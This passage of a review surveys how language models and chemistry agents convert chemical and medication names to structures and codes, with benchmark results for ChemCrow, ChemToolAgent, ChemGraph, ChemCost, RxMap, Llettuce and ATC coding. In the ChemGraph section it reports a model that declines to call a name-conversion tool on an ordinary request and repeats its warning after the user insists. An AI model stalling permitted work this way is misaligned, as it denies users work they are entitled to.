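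Most of the blanks came from 40 shorthand names for reagents, such as Mg(OtBu)₂ and nBu₄NPF₆. Those 40 are 21% of the different names, so the chain failed about twice as often per name as per occurrence. A chemist who looks up an unusual reagent can expect a failure rate closer to the per-name rate. ChemEAGLE resolves far more of this shorthand in normal use because the list of abbreviations covers it.

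By this count the tools never returned a wrong structure, but that probably overstates their accuracy. The 1,542 names that got a structure included only about 150 different ones, and finding no errors among 150 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 2%. The researchers also compared only the skeleton block of the InChIKey, so a wrong stereoisomer counted as correct. They examined the cases where the chain and the reference disagreed, so they would have missed any mistake that both share. Shared mistakes are possible because the researchers used the same chain to convert reagent names when checking how well their human annotators agreed. If any of those structures ended up in the reference data, they were partly comparing the chain with itself.

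If Chen and colleagues had trusted their answer key, its 33 faulty references would have led them to report a 1.9% rate of wrong structures for tools that had made no detectable errors. In other tests too, when a tool scores 98% or 99%, mistakes in the answer key can account for many of its apparent errors.

### Filling the blanks with a language model

When every other step fails, ChemEAGLE asks a language model for the structure and accepts any answer that the chemistry toolkit RDKit can parse. Chen and colleagues tested this last step separately on 57 difficult names: 46 that the other tools couldn't resolve and 11 short abbreviations that match several compounds in online databases. They excluded 16 names with faulty reference structures or no possible answer, leaving 41. They then asked seven models for each structure in a single call and compared InChIKeys. The counts below are calculated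 from the percentages in the paper.

| Model | Right | Valid but wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32 | 7 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 7 | 3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 31 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 29 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29 | 8 | 4 |

The models got 71% to 80% of the names right, much better than general-purpose models did on systematic names in the earlier tests. These models are newer, but the names are also easier for them. KOtBu, for example, is hard for a parser because it breaks the rules of systematic naming, but it appears in many papers and has a small structure. With only 41 names, the differences between models are too small to rank them.

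RDKit would reject the invalid answers and leave those names blank, but it would accept every answer in the "valid but wrong" column. At least two thirds of each model's errors are in that column. Adding the fallback therefore turns most blanks into right answers and some into wrong answers that RDKit would also accept.

Chen and colleagues estimate that Gemini's failures affect at most about 2.6% of all occurrences, which is the 10.6% that the tools left blank multiplied by Gemini's 24.4% failure rate. Seven of Gemini's ten failures were valid but wrong structures, so about 1.8% of occurrences would get a wrong structure and 0.8% would stay blank. The real figure should be lower, because the list of abbreviations resolves most of the shorthand before it reaches the model.

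The estimate leaves out names with no correct structure, such as those garbled when software misread the printed text, because Chen and colleagues didn't score them. In normal use, ChemEAGLE still sends such names to the model, which should give no structure. The test doesn't measure how often the models would invent one instead.

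## Chemistry agents that call name-resolution tools

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it call tools repeatedly before it answers. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems in chemistry, lists identifying the chemical in question as the agent's first task. General-purpose models do this poorly from memory, as Hu and colleagues found with common names. An agent can send the name to a lookup tool instead, but it has to choose to do so and then carry the result unchanged through every later step.

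### The agent loop

ChemCrow, which Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, describe, was one of the first chemistry agents. It combines GPT-4 with 18 tools, including web search, price lookup, safety checks and a planner for chemical syntheses. The prompt gives each tool's name, purpose and expected input, and tells the model to work in a repeating cycle:

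1. **Thought.** The model writes down where the task stands and what to do next.
2. **Action.** It names a tool.
3. **Action Input.** It writes the text to send to that tool, then stops while an ordinary program runs the tool.
4. **Observation.** The program adds the tool's output to the conversation, and the model writes a new Thought.

The cycle ends when the model writes a final answer. The model handles every name and structure as text, so each time it copies or rewrites one, it can accidentally change it to that of a different substance.

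ChemCrow's Name2SMILES tool accepts a name or a CAS number. It searches ChemSpace, an online catalogue of chemicals for sale, then PubChem, and then tries OPSIN. A second tool, Name2CAS, gets CAS numbers from PubChem. Bran and colleagues give "caffeine" and "novastatine" as examples of names a user might enter. "Novastatine" doesn't seem to be the standard name of any drug, and they may have meant lovastatin. To resolve a name like that, either the model or the database has to match it to a drug the user might have meant.

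### Following paracetamol through the loop

In one of ChemCrow's published examples, the user asks for a synthesis of paracetamol along with safety information. The tool descriptions imply roughly this sequence:

| Step | What happens | How the substance could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | The model sends "paracetamol" to Name2SMILES | The model sends a different name, or skips the tool and writes a structure from memory |
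| 2. Lookup | The tool returns CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1 | The first database with a match has another compound under that name |
| 3. Copying | The model copies the string into its next tool call | A misplaced character gives another valid molecule |
| 4. Safety checks | One tool takes a SMILES string or CAS number, and another searches PubChem by name or CAS number | The two checks find different records |
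| 5. Planning | The planner works from the SMILES, and a language model rewrites its output as text | The rewriting changes the name of a reagent |
| 6. Answer | The model explains the result | The model misreads a structure or gives it the wrong name |

Choosing which name to send to the tool is riskier when the user enters a trade name. If a user enters "Tylenol with codeine" and the model sends "paracetamol", it has dropped the codeine before the lookup.

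At the third step, moving one letter in paracetamol's string gives CC(=O)Nc1cccc(O)c1, which is metacetamol, an isomer with the OH group on a different ring carbon. The later tools would accept this string.

The fourth step has a design problem because the agent may look up the same substance more than once. If the lookups return different compounds, the agent can pair a safety report on one with a synthesis of another. Resolving the name once and passing the same identifier to every tool would prevent this.

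ChemCrow made the last kind of error on a different request. The supplement to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* describes five runs of a task that asked for the products of two reactions. The tools predicted the right products every time. One product was CCc1ccc(Cl)cc1, a chlorobenzene ring with a two-carbon chain joined by a single bond. In two of the five runs, GPT-4 described this molecule as a trans-alkene, which would need a double bond in the chain, and then explained the wrong reaction. Better name lookup would not have helped, since the model had the correct string and misread it.

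### What ChemCrow's evaluation measured

Bran and colleagues gave 14 tasks in synthesis, molecular design and chemical reasoning to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without tools. Four expert chemists rated each answer for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completeness, and said which answer they preferred. To hide which system wrote each answer, the researchers shuffled the order and had a model summarise ChemCrow's output in a more ordinary style.

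The chemists preferred ChemCrow overall. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) reports that they gave it 9.24 out of 10, and GPT-4 4.79. White is also one of ChemCrow's developers. GPT-4 did better only on easier tasks, such as the synthesis of paracetamol, which Bran and colleagues attribute to memorised training data. The two systems had similar ratings for reasoning, as expected given that both use the same model.

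The researchers also had GPT-4 grade the answers, and it gave higher marks to GPT-4 without tools than to ChemCrow. In an earlier version of the paper, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) wrote that this grader couldn't distinguish clearly wrong GPT-4 answers from ChemCrow's. In one task, GPT-4 proposed a long synthesis that didn't lead to the target catalyst, and its names for the intermediates often didn't match the reactions it described. The grader still gave this answer the higher mark, with a comment praising its "deep understanding of organic synthesis". Newer models may grade better, but a grader that can't convert names to structures has little chance of detecting a wrong name.

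The evaluation has no score for name-to-structure accuracy. The chemists' ratings offer some indirect evidence. The researchers converted the names and SMILES in each answer to drawings, which would have made wrong structures easier to see. But each rating covers the planning and explanation as well as the lookup. The sample is also too small. Even if each of the 14 tasks had needed one lookup and every lookup had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%. The results support the claim that chemists preferred answers written with these tools, but they don't establish how accurately the names were resolved.

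### The same models with and without tools

*ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) directly compares language models with and without chemistry tools. The researchers, some of whom also built LlaSMol, extended ChemCrow into a new agent with 29 tools, also called ChemToolAgent. They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, inside ChemCrow and inside ChemToolAgent, using 50 questions for each specialised task and 70 high school and college chemistry exam questions.

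*Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) provides paired results for newer models on a task called ChemCost. The agent receives a reaction's ingredients and must calculate their purchase cost per gram of product. After looking up the names, it must find suppliers' prices, choose pack sizes and add up the total.

| Task | Model | No tools | ChemCrow | The study's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic name to SMILES | GPT-4o | 0% | 10% | 64% |
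| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 14% | 68% |
| SMILES to systematic name | GPT-4o | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 2% | 70% |
| Exam questions | GPT-4o | 80.5% | 43.3% | 71.0% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.7% | 68.6% | 70.0% |
| Reaction cost within 25% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | | 34.6% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.1% | | 49.4% |
| | Qwen3.5-Plus | 7.4% | | 50.6% |

Tools greatly improve the cost results, but the improvement may not come from name lookup, because a model without the price database has to guess the prices however well it knows the chemicals. The results with and without tools may also come from different samples, since the benchmark has 1,427 reactions but the published percentages fit samples of 81 with tools and 121 without. The gap between the two results is far too wide for a difference in samples to matter much.

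The way each system failed on names is the more revealing result. Yu and colleagues also report how many answers were valid SMILES, and the counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| System | Right | Valid but wrong | No valid SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 33 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 5 | 30 | 15 |
| ChemCrow with GPT-4o | 5 | 4 | 41 |
| ChemCrow with Claude | 7 | 2 | 41 |
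| ChemToolAgent with GPT-4o | 32 | 18 | 0 |
| ChemToolAgent with Claude | 34 | 16 | 0 |

ChemCrow left 41 of 50 answers blank. It gave few right answers, but far fewer wrong structures than the models did alone. ChemToolAgent got many more names right, and all its failures were valid strings for what was apparently the wrong molecule. Someone who could check the blanks by hand might reasonably prefer ChemCrow's errors if there were fewer blanks.

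So many blanks are surprising because ChemCrow is supposed to fall back on OPSIN. Yu and colleagues found that several of ChemCrow's tools no longer worked properly because nobody had maintained them, although they don't say whether Name2SMILES was one of them. Bran and colleagues had also released only 10 of the original tools in 2023. ChemCrow's 10% and 14% therefore probably reflect the condition of the software in 2024 more than the limits of the approach.

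ChemToolAgent's failures are easier to explain. Its name converter searches PubChem and ChemSpace or uses the neural network STOUT. Unlike OPSIN, STOUT usually produces a structure even for names it can't convert correctly. STOUT alone scored 68% on the same 50 names, so the agent did no better than one of its own tools.

A chemist and two doctoral students examined all 102 errors that ChemToolAgent made with GPT-4o on the specialised tasks and attributed over 99% of them to the tools. The model had nearly always chosen a suitable tool and used it correctly. An agent that used OPSIN, which makes far fewer mistakes than STOUT, should therefore do much better on systematic names, even with the same language model.

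One of the rare exceptions began with a formatting mistake. The question gave a SMILES string for two eye drugs, timolol and brinzolamide, and asked about side effects on the liver and bile ducts. The agent added "SMILES:" to the front of the string, and two tools in turn rejected it as invalid. The agent then described the pair to another language model as a single compound with "isothiazolone and sulfonamide-like structures", although timolol contains no isothiazolone. It gave a wrong answer after reasoning about a substance that was neither of the drugs in the question.

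### Why exam scores fell

A specialised task such as name conversion usually needs one operation that a tool can perform but a language model can't do reliably. Once the agent has called the right tool, it mostly just has to report the output. An exam question may instead need several facts and a chain of reasoning, and tools supply only some of the facts.

Reasoning errors made up over 90% of ChemToolAgent's 64 errors on the exam set with GPT-4o. For example, one question asked for the ratio of two solvents, DMSO and acetonitrile, from the strength of their signals in a spectrum. The agent looked up both names, got both structures right and correctly counted six hydrogen atoms in DMSO and three in acetonitrile. It then set up the right equation, (6 × DMSO) / (3 × acetonitrile) = 1/3, but got 1:9 instead of 1:6.

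The model could have made the same mistake without tools, so such errors alone don't explain why its score fell. Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and reading their output distracts the model from the problem, and that some outputs mislead it. In one case, the agent accepted a web search result that gave silicon as the element with the lowest electron affinity of four, when the answer was calcium.

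Further results suggest that unfamiliarity with the procedure was part of the problem. With five worked examples in the prompt, ChemToolAgent's exam score with Claude rose from 70.0% to 82.9%, above the 78.6% that Claude scored alone with examples. With GPT-4o it rose from 71.0% to 75.7%, still below GPT-4o alone. Tools also helped Claude with college-level calculation problems, raising its score from 60.7% to 65.9%, largely because it could do the arithmetic in Python.

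### An agent that doubted its tool

*ChemGraph* (Pham, Tanikanti and Keçeli, 2025) describes an agent that runs simulations of molecules. A simulation needs a structure, so six of the agent's 13 test tasks start with converting a molecule's name to SMILES. In one of these, the agent only has to give the SMILES for 30 names. In the other five, it goes on to calculate coordinates, vibrations or energies.

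Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored over 87% on each of the six tasks. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, scored as low as 60% on one. Pham and colleagues didn't test the models without tools, so it's unclear from the results how much the name tool contributed. They drew most of the molecules at random from PubChem, which the name tool also appears to search. The test therefore measured whether the models used the tool properly, and provides little evidence of how the agent would handle names missing from PubChem.

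The models failed in different ways on the 30 names. Qwen usually called the tool correctly but made mistakes when extracting the answer from the tool's output. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest score of the three because it sometimes didn't call the tool and instead tried to write the SMILES from memory or declined to answer.

In one case, the name was 1-(2-methylphenyl)-3-(3-methylpyridin-2-yl)urea. Claude replied that this was a systematic name rather than a common one, so the tool might not work, and offered to look for other ways to represent the molecule. When the user told it to call the tool anyway, it repeated the warning, made the call and got the structure. Pham and colleagues scored only the first reply, so they counted this case as a failure.

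The tool's description may have contributed to the refusal. The paper's list of tools describes it only as "Convert a molecule name to a SMILES string", without specifying which kinds of name it accepts. Including one common name and one systematic name as examples might have prevented the refusal, and so might a fixed rule that sends every name to the tool, whatever the model predicts.

Errors were much more common in longer tasks. Two of ChemGraph's tasks involve chemical reactions and need 9 to 12 tool calls, because the agent must look up and simulate each substance separately. GPT-4o-mini completed only 17% and 20% of these. Pham and colleagues then split the work among several agents: one planned it, others handled the substances one at a time, and a final agent saw only their summaries. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose to 77% and 93%, which Pham and colleagues attribute to shorter contexts,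 in which the model is less likely to lose or mix up results.

Newer models also become less accurate as tasks require more steps. In *SciToolAgent-Evo*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on tasks from chemistry, biology and materials science. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent correctly answered 82% of tasks that needed one or two tools and 34% of those that needed five to ten. Its scores for choosing the right tools were almost the same, 84% and 36%, which suggests that most failures began with the choice of tools rather than with reading their output.

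### A separate score for names in ChemCost

*Can Agents Price a Reaction?* scores each stage of the task separately, which most agent benchmarks don't do. The score for the first stage, "grounding", is the share of a reaction's ingredients that the agent identifies. These scores vary widely, in line with how often each agent gave up.

| Model | Reactions with no price given | Ingredients grounded |
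|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 27.3% | 49.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.9% | 47.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.5% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5 | 54.5% | 15.6% |

An agent that can't finish is instructed to return an empty list of ingredients, which scores zero for grounding even if the agent looked up every name correctly. Giving up doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 gave a price for 45.5% of reactions but grounded only 15.6% of ingredients. But in the main results, 93.5% of the ingredients GPT-5 listed were right, so it mostly left ingredients out rather than misidentifying them.

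A more basic weakness of the grounding score is that it only compares the names in the agent's answer with those in the answer key, allowing for synonyms, and never checks a structure. Since the prompt already contains the ingredients' names, a model can score well by copying them. On a similar measure, Qwen3.5-Plus listed 98.4% of the ingredients without tools and 54.3% with them. The drop doesn't mean the model became worse at chemistry, because without tools it could simply repeat the list. GPT-5's 15.6% is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent resolves a chemical name.

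A better test within the same benchmark replaces some of the names with abbreviations and other synonyms. "TEA", for example, can mean triethylamine or triethanolamine, which have different prices. With these substitutions, the share of costs within 10% of the right answer changed by less than four percentage points for each of the five models in the table.

However, the prompt gave the agents each ingredient's molecular weight, which a chemist's request might not include, and the search tool returned the molecular weights of its candidates. Triethylamine has a molecular weight of about 101 and triethanolamine about 149, so an agent could choose between them without understanding the abbreviation. A program that resolves names from a laboratory's stock list could use the same check wherever the list gives molecular weights, but it would not separate isomers such as paracetamol and metacetamol.

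Rewritten or damaged text hurt the agents' performance far more than synonyms did. In another version of the test, the researchers rewrote the reactions as prose or introduced errors typical of scanning software, such as turning CH₃I (iodomethane) into "CH3l", with a lower-case L. The share of Qwen3.5-Plus's costs that were within 10% of the correct value fell from 34.6% to 18.5%. On average, the share of reactions that the five agents gave up on rose by 26 percentage points. These changes affected quantities and layout as well as names, so names account for only part of the loss.

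A model that is good with chemical names can also be poor at using tools. ChemDFM-v2.0 was the most accurate language model in Shen and colleagues' test of systematic names, but its chemistry training had not taught it to work as an agent. In ChemCost, it made almost no tool calls and estimated no costs to within 25% of the correct value.

Finally, the benchmark leaves out many of the hardest names. The researchers used PubChem to find structures for the products and ingredients, and checked them with RDKit. They dropped 311 of the initial 2,205 reactions (14%) because this process didn't give a usable structure for the product or one of the ingredients. A working chemist can't discard those reactions, so an agent in a laboratory would encounter names that its tools can't resolve more often than it does in this test.

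## Mapping medication text to RxNorm and ATC codes with lookup

Medication lists contain misspellings, shortened names, brand names and ingredients joined with slashes, along with strengths, pack sizes and stray symbols from pharmacy software. The test data for *RxMap* (May 2026) include these examples:

| Text as recorded | What makes it hard | Reference answer | RxNorm code |
|---|---|---|---|
| POTASS. CL 10MEQ @@ | abbreviation, strength, stray symbols | potassium chloride | 8591 |
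| PEDIOTIC | brand name for three ingredients | hydrocortisone / neomycin / polymyxin B | 217627 |
| PPA/PYRIL/P-TLOX/PHENIR | four shortened ingredient names | pheniramine / phenylpropanolamine / phenyltoloxamine / pyrilamine | 689741 |
| LOESTRIN FE 1/20 | contraceptive brand that includes iron tablets | ethinyl estradiol / norethindrone, plus ferrous fumarate | 384410, 24941 |
| GS-5885 (NS5A INHIBITOR) | a developer's code instead of a name | ledipasvir | 1591922 |

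RxMap ignores strength and form, and returns only codes for single ingredients or combinations of ingredients.

### How RxMap resolves a string

RxMap combines a language model with RxNorm's approximate matching, which ranks known names by similarity. It handles each string as follows:

1. It removes anything in parentheses, tidies the spacing and puts the text in capitals. It doesn't correct spelling or expand abbreviations.
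2. It sends the text to RxNorm's approximate matching and follows RxNorm's links from the match to an ingredient or combination.
3. It asks the language model to list the active ingredients by their generic names. The prompt includes the lookup's answer, but tells the model to disregard it if it conflicts with the original text.
4. It compares the two lists of ingredients. If they are identical, it accepts the code and labels it high confidence.
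5. If the lists differ, it looks up each ingredient separately to get RxNorm's standard name, then compares again. For example, one list might contain acetylsalicylic acid and codeine, and the other aspirin and codeine phosphate. Both become aspirin and codeine. A match at this stage gets a moderate-confidence label.
6. If the lists still differ, it sets the lookup's list aside and searches for codes that cover the model's ingredients, trying the largest groups first. These mappings get a low-confidence label.

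The last step, subset matching, is for products such as Loestrin Fe. Suppose the model lists ethinyl estradiol, norethindrone and ferrous fumarate, and RxNorm has no code for all three together. RxMap would find the code for the two hormones, remove them from the list and look up the ferrous fumarate, which a program that stopped at the first match could miss.

In RxMap, the language model supplies only ingredient names and the lookup supplies the RxNorm codes. This avoids the kind of failure Ahn and colleagues saw when a model without a server got all 48 concept numbers wrong.

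RxMap's confidence labels show how it reached a code, not the probability that the code is right. Even a high-confidence label needs some caution, because the model receives the lookup's results before it writes its own. If the lookup returns the wrong drug because its name is similar, and the model copies it, both lists will contain the same wrong drug.

### What the model adds to the lookup

RxMap's developers tested it on 22,624 different strings from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US government survey, and on 1,363 from HIV research studies. They compared the full system with its lookup step alone and with the Canadian pipeline for side-effect reports, which accepts RxNorm's best match without further checks. An answer counted as correct only if it had exactly the right RxNorm code.

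| Method | Survey precision | Survey recall | Survey F1 | HIV studies F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian pipeline | 0.244 | 0.236 | 0.240 | 0.720 |
| RxMap's lookup alone | 0.865 | 0.853 | 0.859 | 0.896 |
| RxMap with GPT-5 nano | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.906 | 0.919 |
| RxMap with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.966 | 0.956 |

Gemini was meaningfully more accurate than GPT-5 nano on the survey data, although the paper describes the two models as comparable. Of the codes GPT-5 nano returned, 8.9% were wrong, compared with 3.1% for Gemini. Gemini closed about three quarters of the gap between the lookup's F1 and a perfect score, and GPT-5 nano closed a third. On the HIV data, GPT-5 nano raised precision from 0.896 to 0.942 but left recall almost unchanged (0.895 to 0.898), so it mainly reduced the number of wrong codes.

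The developers attribute the Canadian pipeline's low recall mainly to combination products. That probably doesn't fully explain the survey data, because the pipeline's F1 was only 0.300 even when they gave credit for each correct ingredient. By the same measure, RxMap scored 0.832 with lookup alone and 0.972 with Gemini added.

Every version of RxMap tested included the lookup, so the results show how much a model adds to the lookup, not how well a model would do alone. The developers could have tested a model alone by hiding the lookup's answer from it and scoring the ingredients it listed.

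The lookup alone failed on strings such as "BENZONATE", presumably the cough medicine benzonatate, and "SULFAMET". A model can recognise these as damaged drug names but may still have to guess which drug was meant, since "SULFAMET" could be the start of sulfamethoxazole or sulfamethizole. The test also counted each distinct string once, however often it occurred. Accuracy per prescription may be higher, because common medicines with standard spellings make up much of a real medication list.

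Most of RxMap's remaining errors came from subset matching, and they followed a few patterns:

- It chose a general name over a specific chemical, such as vitamin D instead of cholecalciferol.
- It mapped herbal supplements to an active compound instead of the plant.
- It chose the wrong salt for some branded products.

The developers see this as a tradeoff of tolerating misspellings, because a model that tolerates small spelling differences can also miss small chemical ones. As with aspirin sodium, a wrong salt could affect a dose calculation but would hardly affect a count of how many people take a drug. Most of these errors have low-confidence labels, so a reviewer can find many of them by checking only the results with those labels.

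With Gemini, RxMap took about 3.7 seconds and cost about $0.0002 per string. At that rate, coding all the survey strings one at a time would take about 23 hours and cost less than $5.

### An error in the answer key

One of the ten survey examples printed in *RxMap* is "DIPHEN-ATROP". The reference answer is two separate drugs, diphenhydramine (3498) and atropine (1223). Diphenhydramine is an antihistamine, and the same table lists it as an ingredient of Advil PM.

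The string almost certainly refers to a different drug, diphenoxylate. Greenstone's *DIPHENOXYLATE HYDROCHLORIDE AND ATROPINE SULFATE*, a manufacturer's label, describes a tablet for diarrhoea that contains diphenoxylate with a little atropine to discourage overdose. AutoICD API's *atropine / diphenoxylate*, from a third-party copy of RxNorm, lists the combination under code 594040. Another copy, NDCList's *Atropine / diphenoxylate Oral Tablet*, lists the tablet form as active. The product is also common enough to appear in the survey. ClinCalc's *Atropine; Diphenoxylate*, which uses the same survey's data, estimates that Americans filled about 614,000 prescriptions for it in 2023.

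The mistake would matter in a patient's record because diphenoxylate is chemically related to the opioid meperidine and, according to Greenstone's label, can fatally slow breathing in young children.

It also reverses the scores for this string:

| Answer to "DIPHEN-ATROP" | Precision by code | Recall by code | Precision by ingredient | Recall by ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diphenoxylate / atropine (594040), the right drug | 0/1 | 0/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
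| Diphenhydramine (3498) and atropine (1223), the wrong drug | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |

The answer key misidentifies the tablet, so the scoring gives no credit for the correct code and full credit to any tool that repeats the error.

Ten examples are too few to estimate how many of the 22,624 reference answers are wrong. RxMap with Gemini missed only 3.6% of the reference codes, so if more than 3.6% of those codes are wrong, it must have returned some of the wrong ones. That could easily happen with an abbreviation like "DIPHEN", which fits both drugs. If fewer are wrong, they could still account for a large part of the gap between 0.966 and a perfect score. The comparison between lookup alone and RxMap with Gemini is more reliable, because the gain of almost 11 points is hard to explain by errors in the reference answers unless they are common and favour the model.

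### Models with and without candidates

Mitchell-White, Omdivar and colleagues (2024) do compare a model alone with one that has search results, in tests of another tool, *Llettuce*, which maps informal medicine names to OMOP concepts. Llettuce first searches by meaning, using a small neural network that turns each name into a list of numbers, with similar lists for related names. A language model then suggests a formal name, and an ordinary database query finds its concept number. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, so patient data stays private.

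The researchers compared Llettuce with Usagi, a widely used tool that matches names by spelling, on the first 400 medicines in a Singapore health study. Nurses in the study had typed in what participants said they took. Usagi handled extra words poorly. For "Nasonex (for each nostril)", a nasal spray, its top suggestion was a vitamin tablet and its second was a tetanus vaccine component. Llettuce's search found Nasonex for almost every version of the name in the data.

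Llettuce's search had the right concept among its top five suggestions for 54% of the names, compared with 44% for Usagi. Ahn and colleagues cite these figures as accuracy, but a user would still have to pick the right concept from the five. The figures also exclude the language model's answers. By a looser measure, both tools had at least one relevant concept in the top five for 68% of the names.

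Of the 400 names, 25 had no suitable concept or were impossible to identify, and 39 already matched an OMOP concept exactly. The language models' own results are easier to interpret without these names. For the other 336, Llama gave the right answer 193 times (57%) and GPT-3 231 times (69%). The paper reports lower figures, 48.25% and 57.75%, because it divides by all 400.

Llama mapped 79% of the names correctly when the right concept was in the top five search results, and 34% when it wasn't. Good candidates may have helped, but names that are easy for a search to match may also be easy for a model to map.

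A later version of the paper tests this more directly by giving the same models the names with and without candidates. It adds a second set of names from Nottingham University Hospitals, which are much tidier because they come from a formal vocabulary. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 14B, an open model. It gives the lowest and highest scores because the researchers tried several ways of finding and presenting candidates.

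| Condition | Singapore names correct | Nottingham names correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30.5% | 75.2% |
| With candidates, worst method | 29.0% | 74.3% |
| With candidates, best method | 34.3% | 84.9% |

Candidates usually helped, but the wording of the names mattered far more. Across all the models and both sets, candidates raised the odds of a correct answer by 62%. With that increase, a model that is right half the time would be right about 62% of the time. Even with candidates, the best score for the Singapore names was 45.5%, from Google's open model Gemma.

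Usagi's results vary just as much. Ahn and colleagues cite an evaluation in which it coded 90% of common medications correctly but only 70% of a random selection. A single accuracy figure for any of these tools is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a different medication list.

### Rephrasing the search and filtering the results

In RxMap, the model interprets the text and the lookup searches for it. A model can also help before and after a search. In *Generalizable and Scalable Multistage Biomedical Concept Normalization Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), Nicholas Dobbins used one to suggest up to three other phrasings of each term. A conventional search system then looked up the original and the alternatives, and the model checked each resulting concept individually and rejected any that didn't fit the context.

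Rephrasing is meant to improve recall, because a search for "T2DM" might find nothing while "type 2 diabetes mellitus" succeeds. Filtering is meant to improve precision by removing wrong concepts that a wider search brings in.

Dobbins tested this on 5,523 mentions of diseases and conditions in biomedical abstracts, with two older models and four search systems. The table shows how many percentage points higher F1 was with the full process than with each search system alone.

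| Search system | With GPT-3.5 Turbo | With Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI embeddings (search by meaning) | +16.2 | +21.7 |
| MetaMapLite (dictionary) | +7.3 | +12.2 |
| QuickUMLS (dictionary) | +10.9 | +15.0 |
| BM25 (word matching) | +10.3 | +18.7 |

Rephrasing alone raised recall by more than 10 points for the two dictionary systems. BM25 already had a recall of 77.7%, so it had less to gain. With precision unchanged, even 100% recall would have raised BM25's F1 by at most 13 points. Vicuna raised its F1 by 18.7 points, so at least part of that gain must have come from better precision. GPT-3.5 was better at finding extra concepts through rephrasing, but the smaller, open Vicuna had the higher final F1 with every search system.

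Dobbins acknowledges that these results may not apply to medicines. A model can often suggest several ordinary descriptions of a disease, but it can't usefully paraphrase a brand name unless it can identify the drug.

Dobbins also chose settings that favoured recall, reasoning that researchers usually search for particular codes and can ignore the others. This makes sense for someone looking for patients with heart failure, but a medication list would need a stricter filter to keep out drugs the patient doesn't take.

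### Choosing an ATC code level by level

*RxMap* also adds ATC codes, but only after it has identified the ingredients. The codes come from RxNorm or from RxClass, a related service, whose codes are accepted only if the ingredients are identical. If a combination has no ATC code of its own, RxMap can give codes for its parts and mark the result as partial. The main results don't include a separate score for these codes.

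Chen and colleagues, whose tests on Canadian product names and RABBITS brands appear above, had a language model choose the ATC code itself. ATC had 6,807 codes at five levels in July 2024, too many to list in one prompt, so the researchers asked the model to narrow down the choice one level at a time. For metformin, a diabetes drug, the right choices are:

| Level | Right choice | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
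| 1 | A | alimentary tract and metabolism |
| 2 | A10 | drugs used in diabetes |
| 3 | A10B | drugs that lower blood glucose |
| 4 | A10BA | biguanides |
| 5 | A10BA02 | metformin |

At the first level the model chooses from 14 groups. At each later level it chooses only from the codes under its previous choice, five on average and at most 37. Since every option is a real code, it can't invent one. But it can't return to an earlier level, so a wrong choice at any level rules out the right code.

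The researchers tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on product names from Health Canada and brand names from RABBITS. To protect privacy, they tested prescription entries from Ontario, such as "Senna, if no BM X 2 days", only on Llama models that they could run locally. The table gives the share of answers that were correct down to each level.

| Right down to level | GPT-4o, Canadian products | GPT-4o, RABBITS brands | Llama, Canadian products | Llama, RABBITS brands | Llama, Ontario entries |
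|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.3% | 81.8% | 87.1% | 71.2% | 89.8% |
| 2 | 87.3% | 64.4% | 80.7% | 52.7% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 84.3% | 55.4% | 74.6% | 43.5% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 79.1% | 47.8% | 64.7% | 32.1% | 67.5% |
| 5 (full code) | 78.4% | 39.4% | 60.3% | 19.8% | 49.4% |

Almost half of GPT-4o's errors on Canadian products came at the first level, where it chose the wrong anatomical group out of 14. Some of these errors may have occurred even though the model identified the drug correctly, because a drug can have codes in more than one group. Aspirin, for example, has codes in three. On the Ontario entries, Llama made many of its errors at the last two levels. It usually found the right kind of drug but often not the right substance.

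Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores on RABBITS to its brand names, which rarely resemble generic names. Only 1.4% contain the generic name or form part of it, compared with 43.0% of the Canadian product names. They conclude that the models mostly recognise generic names rather than the products themselves. Finding the ingredients first, as RxMap does, would not remove this weakness, because the model still has to know the brand.

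The researchers also varied what Llama saw at each level. When they showed only the codes, without the names of the groups or substances, it still reached the right full code for 40.0% of Canadian products and 8.4% of RABBITS brands, so it had evidently memorised what many ATC codes mean. Adding definitions to the names raised accuracy by less than one percentage point in both sets, probably because defining a drug class doesn't help a model that doesn't recognise the brand.

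Training on examples helped a smaller model more. After training on the rest of the Canadian and RABBITS names, Llama 3.1 8B got 60.5% of the Canadian test products, 26.4% of the RABBITS brands and 53.1% of the Ontario entries fully right. By that measure, it matched or beat the untrained 70B model on all three sets, although it was less accurate at the first level on RABBITS brands (62.8% against 71.2%).

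The Ontario scores leave out 34 of the 200 entries, which an expert judged too vague for a full code. Of those, 20 were too vague even for the first level. "Digestive enzyme - 1 tablet", for example, identifies a type of product but not a substance. The prompt told the model to choose one of the options and gave it no way to decline, so in practice it would give these entries a full code too.

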